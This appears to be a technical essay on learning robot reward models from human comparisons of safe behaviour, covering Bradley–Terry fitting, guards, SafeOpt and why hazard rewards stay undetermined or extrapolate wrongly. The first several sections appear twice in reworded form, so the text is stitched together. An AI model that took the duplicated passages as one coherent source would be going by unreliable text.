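# Reward models trained only on comparisons of safe behaviour, and how they fail near hazards

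## How comparisons are collected on a machine that must not be damaged

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what people want without requiring them to write it as a formula. People watch pairs of recorded behaviours and pick the better of each pair, a program fits a scoring function to their choices, and the robot then acts to score highly. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its behaviour by pursuing a numerical reward. Roboticists adopted it because the other ways of supplying a reward are hard. Few people can write one by hand for a household task, and inferring one from demonstrations requires near-optimal demonstrations. Bıyık (2022) observes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people steering a many-jointed robot by remote control seldom produce them.

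If a robot that must not be damaged moves carefully while someone records it, every recording is safe, and people compare only safe behaviours. It is then hard to tell from their choices how bad a fall or a collision would be, so a robot that later tries to maximise the fitted score may fall or collide. The risk depends first on where the recordings come from.

### Fitting a reward to choices

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including joint angles, speeds and sometimes a camera image. An action is the command the robot executes at that moment, such as a steering angle. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A reward is a number assigned to a state and an action, where higher is better, and a trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards along it. We cannot directly observe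 the true reward a person has in mind, so we use a function called the reward model, written $\hat r(s,a)$, in its place.

What connects the reward model to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$ are the total learned rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

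$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a room twice, and the model gives the smooth run a total of 5 and the jerky run a total of 3. The formula converts the difference of 2 into a probability of about 0.88 that a person picks the smooth run, whereas equal totals would give 0.5.

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, write in its standard form:

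$$\mathcal L=-\sum\big[\mu\log P(A\succ B)+(1-\mu)\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the compared pairs. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 if the two looked equally good. In the cup example, a vote for the smooth run adds about 0.13 to the loss and a vote for the jerky run adds about 2.13. Training lowers the sum by raising the total rewards of the trajectories people chose relative to those they rejected. Learning is slow because a clip may contain a hundred states and the person gives only one judgment for all of them. Bıyık considers this lack of information an important limitation of the approach.

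### From reward model to behaviour

After the reward model is fitted, an optimizer searches for behaviour with a high total learned reward. The optimizer can be a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a policy over many trials, or a planner. Kazantzidis and colleagues use a planning method called model predictive control. It generates many candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead and adds up the learned reward along each prediction. It then executes the first steps of the best sequence and plans again.

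The stages can be repeated. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes how they alternate in the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, an origin of the method in its current form. A policy is trained on the current reward model and produces new trajectories, people compare these, and the reward model is fitted again. Repeating the stages also helps catch errors. If a policy has learned to score well by toppling over, it will do so in the next batch of clips, where a person sees it and votes against it. This check requires letting the machine topple.

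### What changes on hardware

A simulated robot can be reset with a keystroke after a fall, but on hardware even a minor fall takes time to recover from. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) had three people tune the backflip of a small quadcopter by comparing flights. The median trial took 25 seconds when the drone stayed up and 75 seconds when it crashed. The paper defines a crash as unwanted behaviour that leaves the system recoverable, so it does not address drones damaged beyond repair. Hazards are a harder problem because they are states that cause serious or irreversible harm, such as a bad fall, a collision or a broken part. *OHP-RL* (2026), which describes a method of training robot arms with human help, lists unstable contacts, hardware stress and irreversible failure states among the results of careless exploration.

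People near the robot must be protected too. *PrioriTouch* (2025) deals with robots that touch a person with the whole length of the arm. Such a robot has to learn which contacts the person minds most, but trying a different order of priorities can increase the force elsewhere on the person's body. So the robot retreats to a predefined safe pose after each piece of feedback, and risky trials are run in a simulated copy.

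Ordinary trial and error cannot solve this problem. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, note that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Kazantzidis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would have to bump into a post to learn to avoid doing so.

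### Where robot comparisons came from in 2025 and 2026

Much of the research on learning human preferences for robots avoids the risk of damage by working only in simulation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method on four simulated walking and running bodies, using a script in place of human judges and adding artificial noise to imitate their mistakes. Studies that use real robots don't always restrict what the robots do. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran six manipulation tasks in simulation and four in the real world. Its method steers the robot towards states that score well and that it has rarely visited, which is sensible if the worst outcome is as minor as a dropped block.

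The largest collections contain hardly any new human judgements. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms and built the comparisons by rule, partly because human preference labels on robot trajectories are scarce. They ranked an expert demonstration above a failed attempt at the same instruction, a robot doing the instructed task above one doing another task, and a video running forwards above the same video with a section rewound. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also pairs successes with failures, using recordings from a fleet of five robot arms, and describes the practice as common in recent robot reward models. Many of the task sets in those recordings contained far more failures than successes.

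I doubt that the many failures in current robot data remove the worry about all-safe recordings, because of what counts as "failure" in these collections.

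## How comparisons are collected on a machine that must not be damaged

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what people want by having them compare recorded behaviours. They pick the better of each pair, and a program fits a scoring function, called a reward function, to their choices. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that scores highly. Roboticists adopted the method because other ways of supplying a reward are hard. Few people can write a reward function by hand for a household task. Inferring one from demonstrations requires near-optimal demonstrations, and Bıyık (2022) observes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people steering a many-jointed robot by remote control often fail to produce them.

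If a robot moves carefully to avoid damage while it is being recorded, every recording is safe, and people compare only safe behaviours. It is then hard to tell from their choices how bad a fall or a collision would be, and a robot later trained to maximise the reward fitted to those choices may fall or collide. How likely that is depends primarily on where the recordings come from.

### Fitting a reward to choices

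A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, using joint angles, speeds and perhaps a camera image. An action is a command the robot executes in that state, such as a steering angle. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A reward is a number assigned to a state and an action, where higher is better, and a trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards along it. Nobody can directly observe the reward a person has in mind, so we use a function called the reward model, written $\hat r(s,a)$, in its place.

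What connects the reward model to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$ are the total learned rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a room twice, and the model gives the smooth run a total of 5 and the jerky run a total of 3. The difference is 2, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that a person picks the smooth run. If the totals were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

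Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, write in its standard form:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum\big[\mu\log P(A\succ B)+(1-\mu)\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

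The sum runs over all the compared pairs. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 if the two looked equally good. In the cup example, a vote for the smooth run adds about 0.13 to the loss and a vote for the jerky run adds about 2.13. Training lowers the sum by raising the totals of the trajectories people chose relative to the ones they rejected. Training is slow because a clip may contain a hundred states, and the person gives only one judgement of the whole clip. Bıyık considers it an important limitation that each comparison gives so little information.

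### From reward model to behaviour

After the reward model is fitted, an optimizer searches for behaviour with a high total learned reward. The optimizer can be a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy over many trials, or a planner. Kazantzidis and colleagues use model predictive control, a planning method that generates many candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead and adds up the learned reward along each prediction. It then executes the first steps of the best sequence and plans again.

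The stages can be repeated, as in the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, an origin of the method in its current form. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) summarises the cycle: the current reward model is used to train a policy, the policy produces new trajectories, people compare them, and the reward model is fitted again. Repeating the cycle also helps catch errors. If the policy has found a way to score well by toppling over, people can see this in the next batch of clips and vote against it, but only if the machine is allowed to topple.

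### What changes on hardware

A simulated robot can be reset with a keypress after a fall, but on hardware even a minor fall takes time to recover from. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) had three people tune a small quadcopter's backflip by comparing flights. The median trial took 25 seconds when the drone stayed up and 75 seconds when it crashed. The paper defines a crash as unwanted behaviour that leaves the system recoverable, which excludes crashes that destroy the drone. It is harder to deal with hazards, which are states that cause serious or irreversible harm, such as a bad fall, a collision or a broken part. *OHP-RL* (2026), which describes a way of training robot arms with human help, lists unstable contacts, hardware stress and irreversible failure states among the results of unsafe exploration.

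Collecting comparisons can also endanger people near the robot. *PrioriTouch* (2025) deals with robots that touch a person along the whole length of their arms. Such a robot has to learn which contacts the person minds most, but trying a different order of priorities can raise the force elsewhere on the person's body. The robot therefore retreats to a predefined safe pose after each piece of feedback and does the risky trials in simulation.

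Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Kazantzidis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would have to bump into a post to learn not to.

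### Where robot comparisons came from in 2025 and 2026

Some research on robot preferences avoids the risk of damage by using only simulation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method on four simulated walking and running robots, with a script replacing the human judges and added noise imitating their mistakes. Researchers who use hardware don't always restrict what it does. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers six manipulation tasks in simulation and four in the real world, and its method steers the robot towards high-scoring states that it has rarely visited. This is sensible if the worst outcome is minor, such as a dropped block.

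Work at the largest scale uses no new human judgements. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) assembled over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms and built the comparisons by rule, because human preference labels on robot trajectories are scarce. The rules rank an expert demonstration above a failed attempt at the same instruction, a robot doing the instructed task above one doing some other task, and a video running forwards above the same video with a stretch of it rewound. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also pairs successes with failures, using recordings from a fleet of five robot arms, and describes the practice as common in recent robot reward models. Many of the task sets in those recordings contain far more failures than successes.

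Current robot data contain many failures, but they probably don't resolve the worry about all-safe recordings, because a robot can fail at a task without being in danger. One of the tasks in the five-arm recordings is moving a mushroom from a bowl to a table. An arm that drops the mushroom has failed, but it is undamaged and can try again. Failures like this give a reward model many examples of incompetence but few of danger. Some of the million trajectories may well include hard collisions, but the label "failed" doesn't distinguish them from a dropped mushroom.

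People still compare real runs. *No Free Checker* describes RoboArena, a project that ranks finished policies through double-blind human comparisons. In *CHOP* (2026), people compare a navigation robot's recorded path with alternative paths it might have taken. Menn and colleagues had judges compare each new trial with the best one so far, on the quadcopter, a swinging pendulum and a self-balancing unicycle robot. Each judge of the quadcopter's backflips saw two or three crashes in 15 flights. A laboratory can collect comparisons this way when a crash adds a minute to the experiment. If a crash could destroy the robot or hurt someone, the alternative is conservative exploration, which means collecting data only from behaviour believed to be safe.

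### Careful operators

In the simplest method, an operator drives the robot with instructions to avoid danger while a recorder logs states and actions. A program cuts the log into short clips and draws pairs of them, and a judge marks each pair as first better, second better or no difference. Kazantzidis and colleagues start from a similar archive of past trajectories without rewards, but they do not rely on the operators having been careful. A stricter method limits comparisons to behaviours chosen in advance. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) let exoskeleton users compare only gaits from a precomputed library designed for stable walking.

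Caution of this kind takes little effort and no mathematics, but it narrows the recordings more than the instructions require. Someone told not to drive off a loading dock will usually avoid its edge too, so the log tends to lack near-boundary states, which are still safe but from which a small change leads to a hazard. Gu and colleagues make a related criticism of a method that imitates a predefined safe policy and explores outwards from it, because the abilities of that starting policy can severely limit what the robot finds.

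### Guards

A guard, which can be a person or a program, lets the robot explore on its own but checks each proposed action before the motors receive it and steps in if necessary. Gu and colleagues describe three designs for the program. For example, suppose an arm may move no faster than 0.2 metres per second near a table edge, and its policy would otherwise choose 0.5. An action mask removes 0.5 from the options before the policy chooses. Action replacement lets the policy choose 0.5, then substitutes a known safe action, such as stopping. Action projection substitutes the nearest permitted action, here 0.2.

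All of these designs depend on knowing beforehand which actions are unsafe, and that knowledge may be wrong. In one method that Gu and colleagues review, a formal check on a model of the robot's surroundings selects the safe actions. If the model is wrong, the check lets unsafe actions through. Human supervisors know more but get tired, and Gu and colleagues consider the labour prohibitive for complex real-world tasks. One remedy is to train a model on the human's interventions and have it take over the monitoring.

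A guard can stay on after training, but during data collection it also filters what the judge sees, because the recorded trajectory contains only the actions the robot carried out. With projection, the arm slows down near the edge and carries on. The clip doesn't show that the policy chose a faster motion, or what would have followed. A plain comparison of two finished clips therefore loses the intervention, though some methods keep it as evidence. *OHP-RL*, for example, treats a human's corrections of a robot arm as preference signals.

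### Certifying a trial before it runs

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, relies on calculation where the other approaches rely on an operator's judgement or a guard's rules. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that find good settings in few experiments by keeping a statistical estimate of how each untried setting would perform. SafeOpt usually searches over controller settings, such as how strongly a drone corrects a position error, and the robot produces a trajectory by running each one. Each setting also has a safety margin that the experimenter can measure. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) suggest using the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run as this margin.

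Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, lay out the algorithm. In outline:

1. Begin with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. From the measurements so far, compute a lower and an upper bound on the safety margin of every setting.
3. Certify a new setting if a certified neighbour's lower bound, minus the most the margin could change over the distance between them, still clears the threshold.
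4. Among the certified settings, pick out those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the certified set, run the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and return to step 2.

A setting $x'$ is added to the safe set when $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. Here $\ell(x)$ is the lower bound at a certified setting $x$, $d$ is the distance between $x$ and $x'$, $L$ is the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and $h$ is the threshold.

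In an example with one dial, the safety threshold is 0 and the margin changes by at most 1 for each unit the dial moves. The robot runs with the dial at 0, and the measured margin is 2. Ignoring measurement noise, every setting up to 2 units away is now certified, because 2 − 1 × 2 = 0. A setting of 2.5 is not certified, because its margin could be as low as −0.5. Next the robot runs with the dial at 2. If the margin there is 1.5, the certified range extends to 3.5, but if it is 0.2, the range extends only to 2.2. The steps therefore get smaller as the hazard gets nearer. Noise also makes them smaller. If the true margin at 0 could be as low as 1.4 given the measurement of 2, the first step can be at most 1.4 units.

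The rule also prevents the algorithm from trying some safe settings. If a strip of unsafe settings separates two safe regions and the search starts in one of them, it cannot reach the other. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this and measure their algorithm against the best setting in the safely reachable region, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall. They tested it on a real quadrotor, tuning two settings of a simple controller over a range that deliberately included values certain to crash the vehicle. They counted a setting as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the starting controller, and in 30 flights the algorithm never tried an unsafe one.

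That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the thirty flights make up only one run of the algorithm, and the algorithm's guarantee depends on how wide the bounds are. The widths that theory calls for are often too cautious to allow any exploration, so most practitioners set them by rule of thumb, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. Fiedler and colleagues tested such rules of thumb by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated problem, and 2,862 of the runs broke the safety limit at least once. At that rate, a single run would be likely to stay within the limit. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 110 hardware studies in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, are less critical. They conclude that the rules of thumb often void the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. SafeOpt can also be too cautious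 to be much use. In simulated tests by Menn and colleagues, with every assumption met, it had few crashes but found settings no better than random search did.

SafeOpt works from measured numbers, so it needs some adapting to collect comparisons. One option is to expand the certified region first and then look for the best setting, as in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). That method does not require safety and quality to be related or even comparable, so in principle a sensor could measure the safety margin while people's choices indicate quality. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (October 2026) combines the two more directly, with an algorithm that picks pairs for people to compare while tracking safety relative to a known baseline. Its constraint applies to the cumulative total, so it can allow a bad trial if earlier trials built up a surplus. That is reasonable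 when a bad trial means an uncomfortable ride, but not when it could break someone's neck.

### What reaches the comparison set

When conservative exploration works as intended, both trajectories in every pair are safe. A pair can compare a fast turn with a slow one, a smooth reach with a jerky one, or a short route with a scenic one. Some pairs may also include near-boundary states. These are most likely to come from SafeOpt, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found that it spends its early trials mostly at the edge of the certified region. That edge can lie well short of the real hazard.

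A trajectory that ends in a hazard enters the dataset only by accident, when an operator makes a mistake, a guard's model is wrong or a bound fails. During collection, the operator knows what to steer around, the guard has a rule for what to block, and SafeOpt measures a margin for every trial. A comparison records only which of two safe clips a person preferred, so it loses this information about the hazard, except where the judge happens to favour the clip that stays further from the edge. As a result, no term in the cross-entropy loss contains the total reward of a trajectory that ends in a fall.

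## What safe comparisons determine about the reward, and what they leave open

Suppose a rover has to drive across a grid to a goal. Its owner wants it to receive a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for each step, and −50 for entering a hazard cell, such as a pit. The rover can go around the pit in 8 steps, for a total reward of 10 − 4 = 6. It can also go straight through in 4 steps, which wrecks its suspension but still gets it to the goal, for a total of 10 − 2 − 50 = −42.

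Careful operators made the recordings, so the rover never enters the pit. People's choices between these recordings can teach the reward model a lot about the goal and the steps. Suppose it learns the right values for both but assigns the pit a value of zero. The safe route then scores 6 and the short route scores 10 − 2 = 8, so an optimizer picks the short route. The regret, meaning the true reward lost by not following the best policy, is 6 − (−42) = 48.

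Zero is the value that common training methods tend to produce for the pit, and some methods produce worse.

### Why the pit's weight never moves

A linear reward makes the argument easiest to follow. It is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and action. Three features are enough for the rover: whether it reaches the goal, how many steps it takes and how many pit cells it enters. Summing each feature along a trajectory $A$ gives a list of totals, $\Phi(A)$. The safe route has $\Phi=(1,8,0)$ and the short route has $\Phi=(1,4,1)$. The total reward is $w\cdot\Phi(A)$, where $w$ is the list of weights, and the true weights are $w^*=(10,-0.5,-50)$.

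The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two total rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write it for linear rewards in terms of the difference in features, $x=\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

Anything the two trajectories have in common cancels out of the comparison. If a judge compares the 8-step route with a safe 10-step route, the difference is $x=(0,-2,0)$, and the true weights give a probability of 0.73 that the judge picks the shorter one. Changing the pit weight to 0 or to +50 leaves that probability at 0.73. The goal cancels too, because both routes reach it. To learn the goal's weight, the program needs at least one pair in which only one route reaches the goal.

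Training adjusts each weight by following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which for feature $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_k}=\sum_i (P_i-\mu_i)\,x_{i,k}$$

Here $P_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge picks the first trajectory of pair $i$, $\mu_i$ is the recorded choice, and $x_{i,k}$ is the difference in feature $k$. For the pit, $x_{i,k}$ is zero in every pair, so the gradient for the pit weight is zero whatever people chose, and the weight keeps its starting value. Many programs also use a regularizer, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting, which instead pulls the pit weight towards zero. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weights. If that distribution initially treats the weights as independent, the comparisons leave the distribution for the pit weight unchanged.

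The same gap can appear when a person writes the reward by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a robot's reward function in a world of grass, dirt and targets. Because that world has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, and the tests cannot distinguish them. When lava is present, a robot following the designer's reward drives straight through it. In a harder version of the task, lava has no feature of its own. The robot's terrain classifier, which has never encountered lava, gives it a meaningless label, so the reward is arbitrary. Real robots are probably closer to the harder version, since few have a dedicated feature for hazards such as pits.

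### Ten times more comparisons

Zhu and colleagues summarise what a set of comparisons covers with the covariance matrix of feature differences:

$$\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

Take two comparisons. The first is the one above, with $x=(0,-2,0)$. In the second, one run reaches the goal in 8 steps and the other gives up after 12, so $x=(1,-4,0)$. The matrix is

$$\Sigma_D=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-2&0\\-2&10&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

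If we change the weights by $v$, $v^\top\Sigma_D v$ is the average squared change in the reward differences between the compared trajectories. A null direction is a change for which this is zero, so it alters none of the model's predictions about the recorded pairs. Here $(0,0,1)$, which changes only the pit weight, is a null direction. No null direction changes the goal or step weight, so enough comparisons of these two kinds would determine both weights.

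Zhu and colleagues also give a bound on the error of the fitted weights $\hat w$. Under certain regularity conditions, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sqrt{(\hat w-w^*)^\top\Sigma_D(\hat w-w^*)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 divides the right-hand side by about 3.2, so the estimates of the goal and step weights improve. But every new safe comparison has a zero as its third entry, so the third row and column of the matrix stay at zero. If $\hat w$ had the correct goal and step weights but a pit weight that was off by 50, the left-hand side would be zero and the bound would hold for any $n$. Pessimistic methods use the same matrix to build confidence sets, which are ranges of weights consistent with the data.

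Even unlimited comparisons would not help if they were all of safe behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that infinite data would determine the reward of every possible transition (a move from one state to another by some action) if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover every possible stretch of behaviour. Only the rewards of impossible transitions would remain undetermined. If people compare only complete runs from a starting state, the rewards of unreachable transitions are also undetermined, along with some adjustments that don't affect which policy is best.

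These results are encouraging for a dataset that includes falls. But if a guard keeps the rover out of the pit during recording, the pit is unreachable, and its reward can take any value. This matters once someone removes the guard and the rover can reach the pit. Skalse and colleagues consider learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. They conclude that if the reachable states are very different, no guarantees are possible, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

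### How much worse is worse?

Safe comparisons can show the size of a trade-off as well as its direction, because people's choices are inconsistent. If 73% of judges choose a run that is two steps shorter, the formula gives a reward difference of 1, or 0.5 per step. Perfectly consistent judges would always choose the shorter run, which would show only that steps lower the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that the estimate of size depends heavily on the noise in people's choices having exactly the form the formula assumes.

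People probably judge pits consistently. Suppose a run through the pit gets into the dataset by accident and every judge rejects it. Training then lowers the pit weight, but a weight of −15 predicts unanimous rejection about as well as the true weight of −50, so the regularizer largely determines how negative the weight becomes. The size matters when the danger is uncertain. If the short route has a 10% chance of ending in the pit, its true expected value is 8 − 5 = 3, less than the safe route's 6. With a pit weight of −15, its expected value appears to be 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, so the rover takes the short route.

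*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) has a similar example. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss of 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent judge ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the rankings don't determine which action is better. Adding a few accidental crashes to the dataset would therefore help less than one might hope.

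### Judges who can see the pit coming

All of this assumes that judges add up the rewards within a clip. They may instead judge where the clip is heading. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the paper suggests that most people would probably prefer the second. It proposes that people choose the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. In a test on 1,812 choices by 50 people about a delivery van on a grid, the regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing.

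Safe clips can carry some information about hazards. If the rover skirts the pit at speed, a judge may mark the clip down even though nothing went wrong, and a reward model that sums rewards can fit this choice by lowering the score of cells near the pit. But this information is weak, because a judge who puts the chance of slipping in at 1% should take off only about half a point, the same as the penalty for a single step. It also requires recordings made close to the pit, which careful operators tend to avoid.

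### When the score keeps rising past the edge

A weight of zero for the pit is not the worst case. Suppose the pit has a straight edge, and the recorded routes pass it at a distance of 1, 2 or 3 metres. Routes that pass closer are shorter:

| Distance from the edge | Steps | True total | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 12 | 4 | yes |
| 2 m | 10 | 5 | yes |
| 1 m | 8 | 6 | yes |
| −1 m (across the pit) | 4 | −42 | no |

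People tend to choose the routes closer to the edge because they are shorter. If the reward model has a feature for distance as well as one for steps, it has no way to tell which of them people care about. A metre closer always goes with two steps fewer, so the comparisons determine only that the two together are worth 1 point:

$$2w_{\text{steps}}+w_{\text{distance}}=-1$$

The true weights, −0.5 for steps and 0 for distance, satisfy this equation. Weights of 0 for steps and −1 for distance also satisfy it, but they would reward the rover for approaching the pit and ignore how long it takes. A light penalty on the squared weights selects the smallest pair that fits, −0.4 for steps and −0.2 for distance. The rover then gains 0.2 for each metre it moves towards the pit, even if the move saves no steps, and the reward keeps increasing past the edge, where the distance becomes negative.

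An 8-step route that goes 4 metres into the pit is as long as the safe route. With the right step weight and zero weights for distance and the pit, the two routes would tie. With the fitted weights, the route through the pit scores 5 × 0.2 = 1 point higher, so the optimizer prefers it, although its true total is −44 at best. If judges had instead marked down routes for passing close to the pit, the fitted distance weight would have had the opposite sign, and extrapolating it into the pit would have protected the rover.

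Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a trend of the harmful kind in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward function. Most of the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's usually meant a better run. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

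Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but those came from the same kind of runs as the training data. The policy trained on it scored −27 on the true reward and succeeded 60% of the time, whereas a policy trained on the true reward scored 129 and succeeded 99% of the time. Tien and colleagues' recordings came from an expert policy with added noise, not from careful exploration, and the space behind the head was rare in them because feeding happens in front of the face. Operators who deliberately kept the spoon away from the back of the head would make the imbalance worse.

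### What neural networks put in the gap

Most current reward models are neural networks, which can learn their own features and don't have to be linear. This helps within the recorded range. Outside it, the predictions depend on the network's architecture and initial weights, and can go wrong in several ways.

Suppose one of the network's inputs is a pit sensor that read zero in every recording. Every term in the gradient of a first-layer weight on that input is multiplied by the input's value, so the gradient is always zero. A linear model might start its pit weight at zero, but networks normally start with random weights. When the sensor first reads 1, those random weights affect the input to the trained layers above, and the score may go up or down. If training includes a regularizer, it shrinks the random weights towards zero, and the network comes to ignore the sensor.

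Networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, tend to continue trends beyond their training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved for an idealised two-layer network that predictions approach a straight line as inputs move away from the origin beyond the training data. In their experiments, the predictions of networks of various depths and widths became almost perfectly linear soon after inputs left the training range. Such predictions are accurate if the true function is also linear and the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, errors outside the data were much larger, even for a linear function. The pit sensor is also constant during training. Xu and colleagues note that their coverage condition is stricter than the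 requirement that a linear model's data have full rank (no null directions), so a network needs more varied data than a linear model does.

The networks of Tien and colleagues used a variant of ReLU, which fits with the feeding robot's straight-line mistake. Other units are less well understood. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution that the theorem covers only ReLU. They tested a network of GELU units, a smooth alternative. The network's predictions diverged from the true function on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side, which suggests that the network should too.

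Networks that take images or text as input may behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on eight datasets, predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction possible without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

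None of those datasets involved a reward model trained on comparisons. If such a model behaved the same way, it would give a camera image of the pit roughly the score of an ordinary cell. This would be better than a rising trend, but still far from −50. Even the constant would be somewhat arbitrary, because a model that gives every step the same reward predicts a tie between any two clips of equal length, whatever that reward is.

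What a network learns can also depend on chance. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes small grid tasks in which a misleading feature is correlated with success. In one task, an agent carries a glass of water past a row of lava cells. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. Over five runs with different random seeds, standard training had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between methods to how often the reward model learned the misleading feature.

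A network pretrained on large collections of video might do better, since some of the videos may show things falling into holes. That knowledge would come from the pretraining data, and the safe comparisons can't show whether it applies to this rover and this pit, so someone would have to check that another way.

### Why reweighting doesn't help

Inverse propensity weighting is a standard correction for unevenly sampled data. It divides each observation's contribution to the loss by its probability of being included. If a recorder keeps only one in ten of the clips filmed at dusk, each kept clip counts ten times. If it keeps one in a hundred of the clips recorded near the pit, each counts a hundred times, which still works but gives noisier estimates.

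Reweighting cannot correct for the missing clips from inside the pit. Operators and guards keep the rover out because entering would be bad, so the clips are missing because of the quantity the reward model is supposed to learn. Their probability of inclusion is zero, so a weight that divides by it is undefined, and there is no clip to apply the weight to.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analyse this failure in systems such as film recommenders, which learn from logs of past recommendations and their rewards. If the system never recommended some films, inverse propensity weighting treats those films as having a reward of zero. For the rover, an untried action worth −50 counts as 0, so the estimate is 50 too high.

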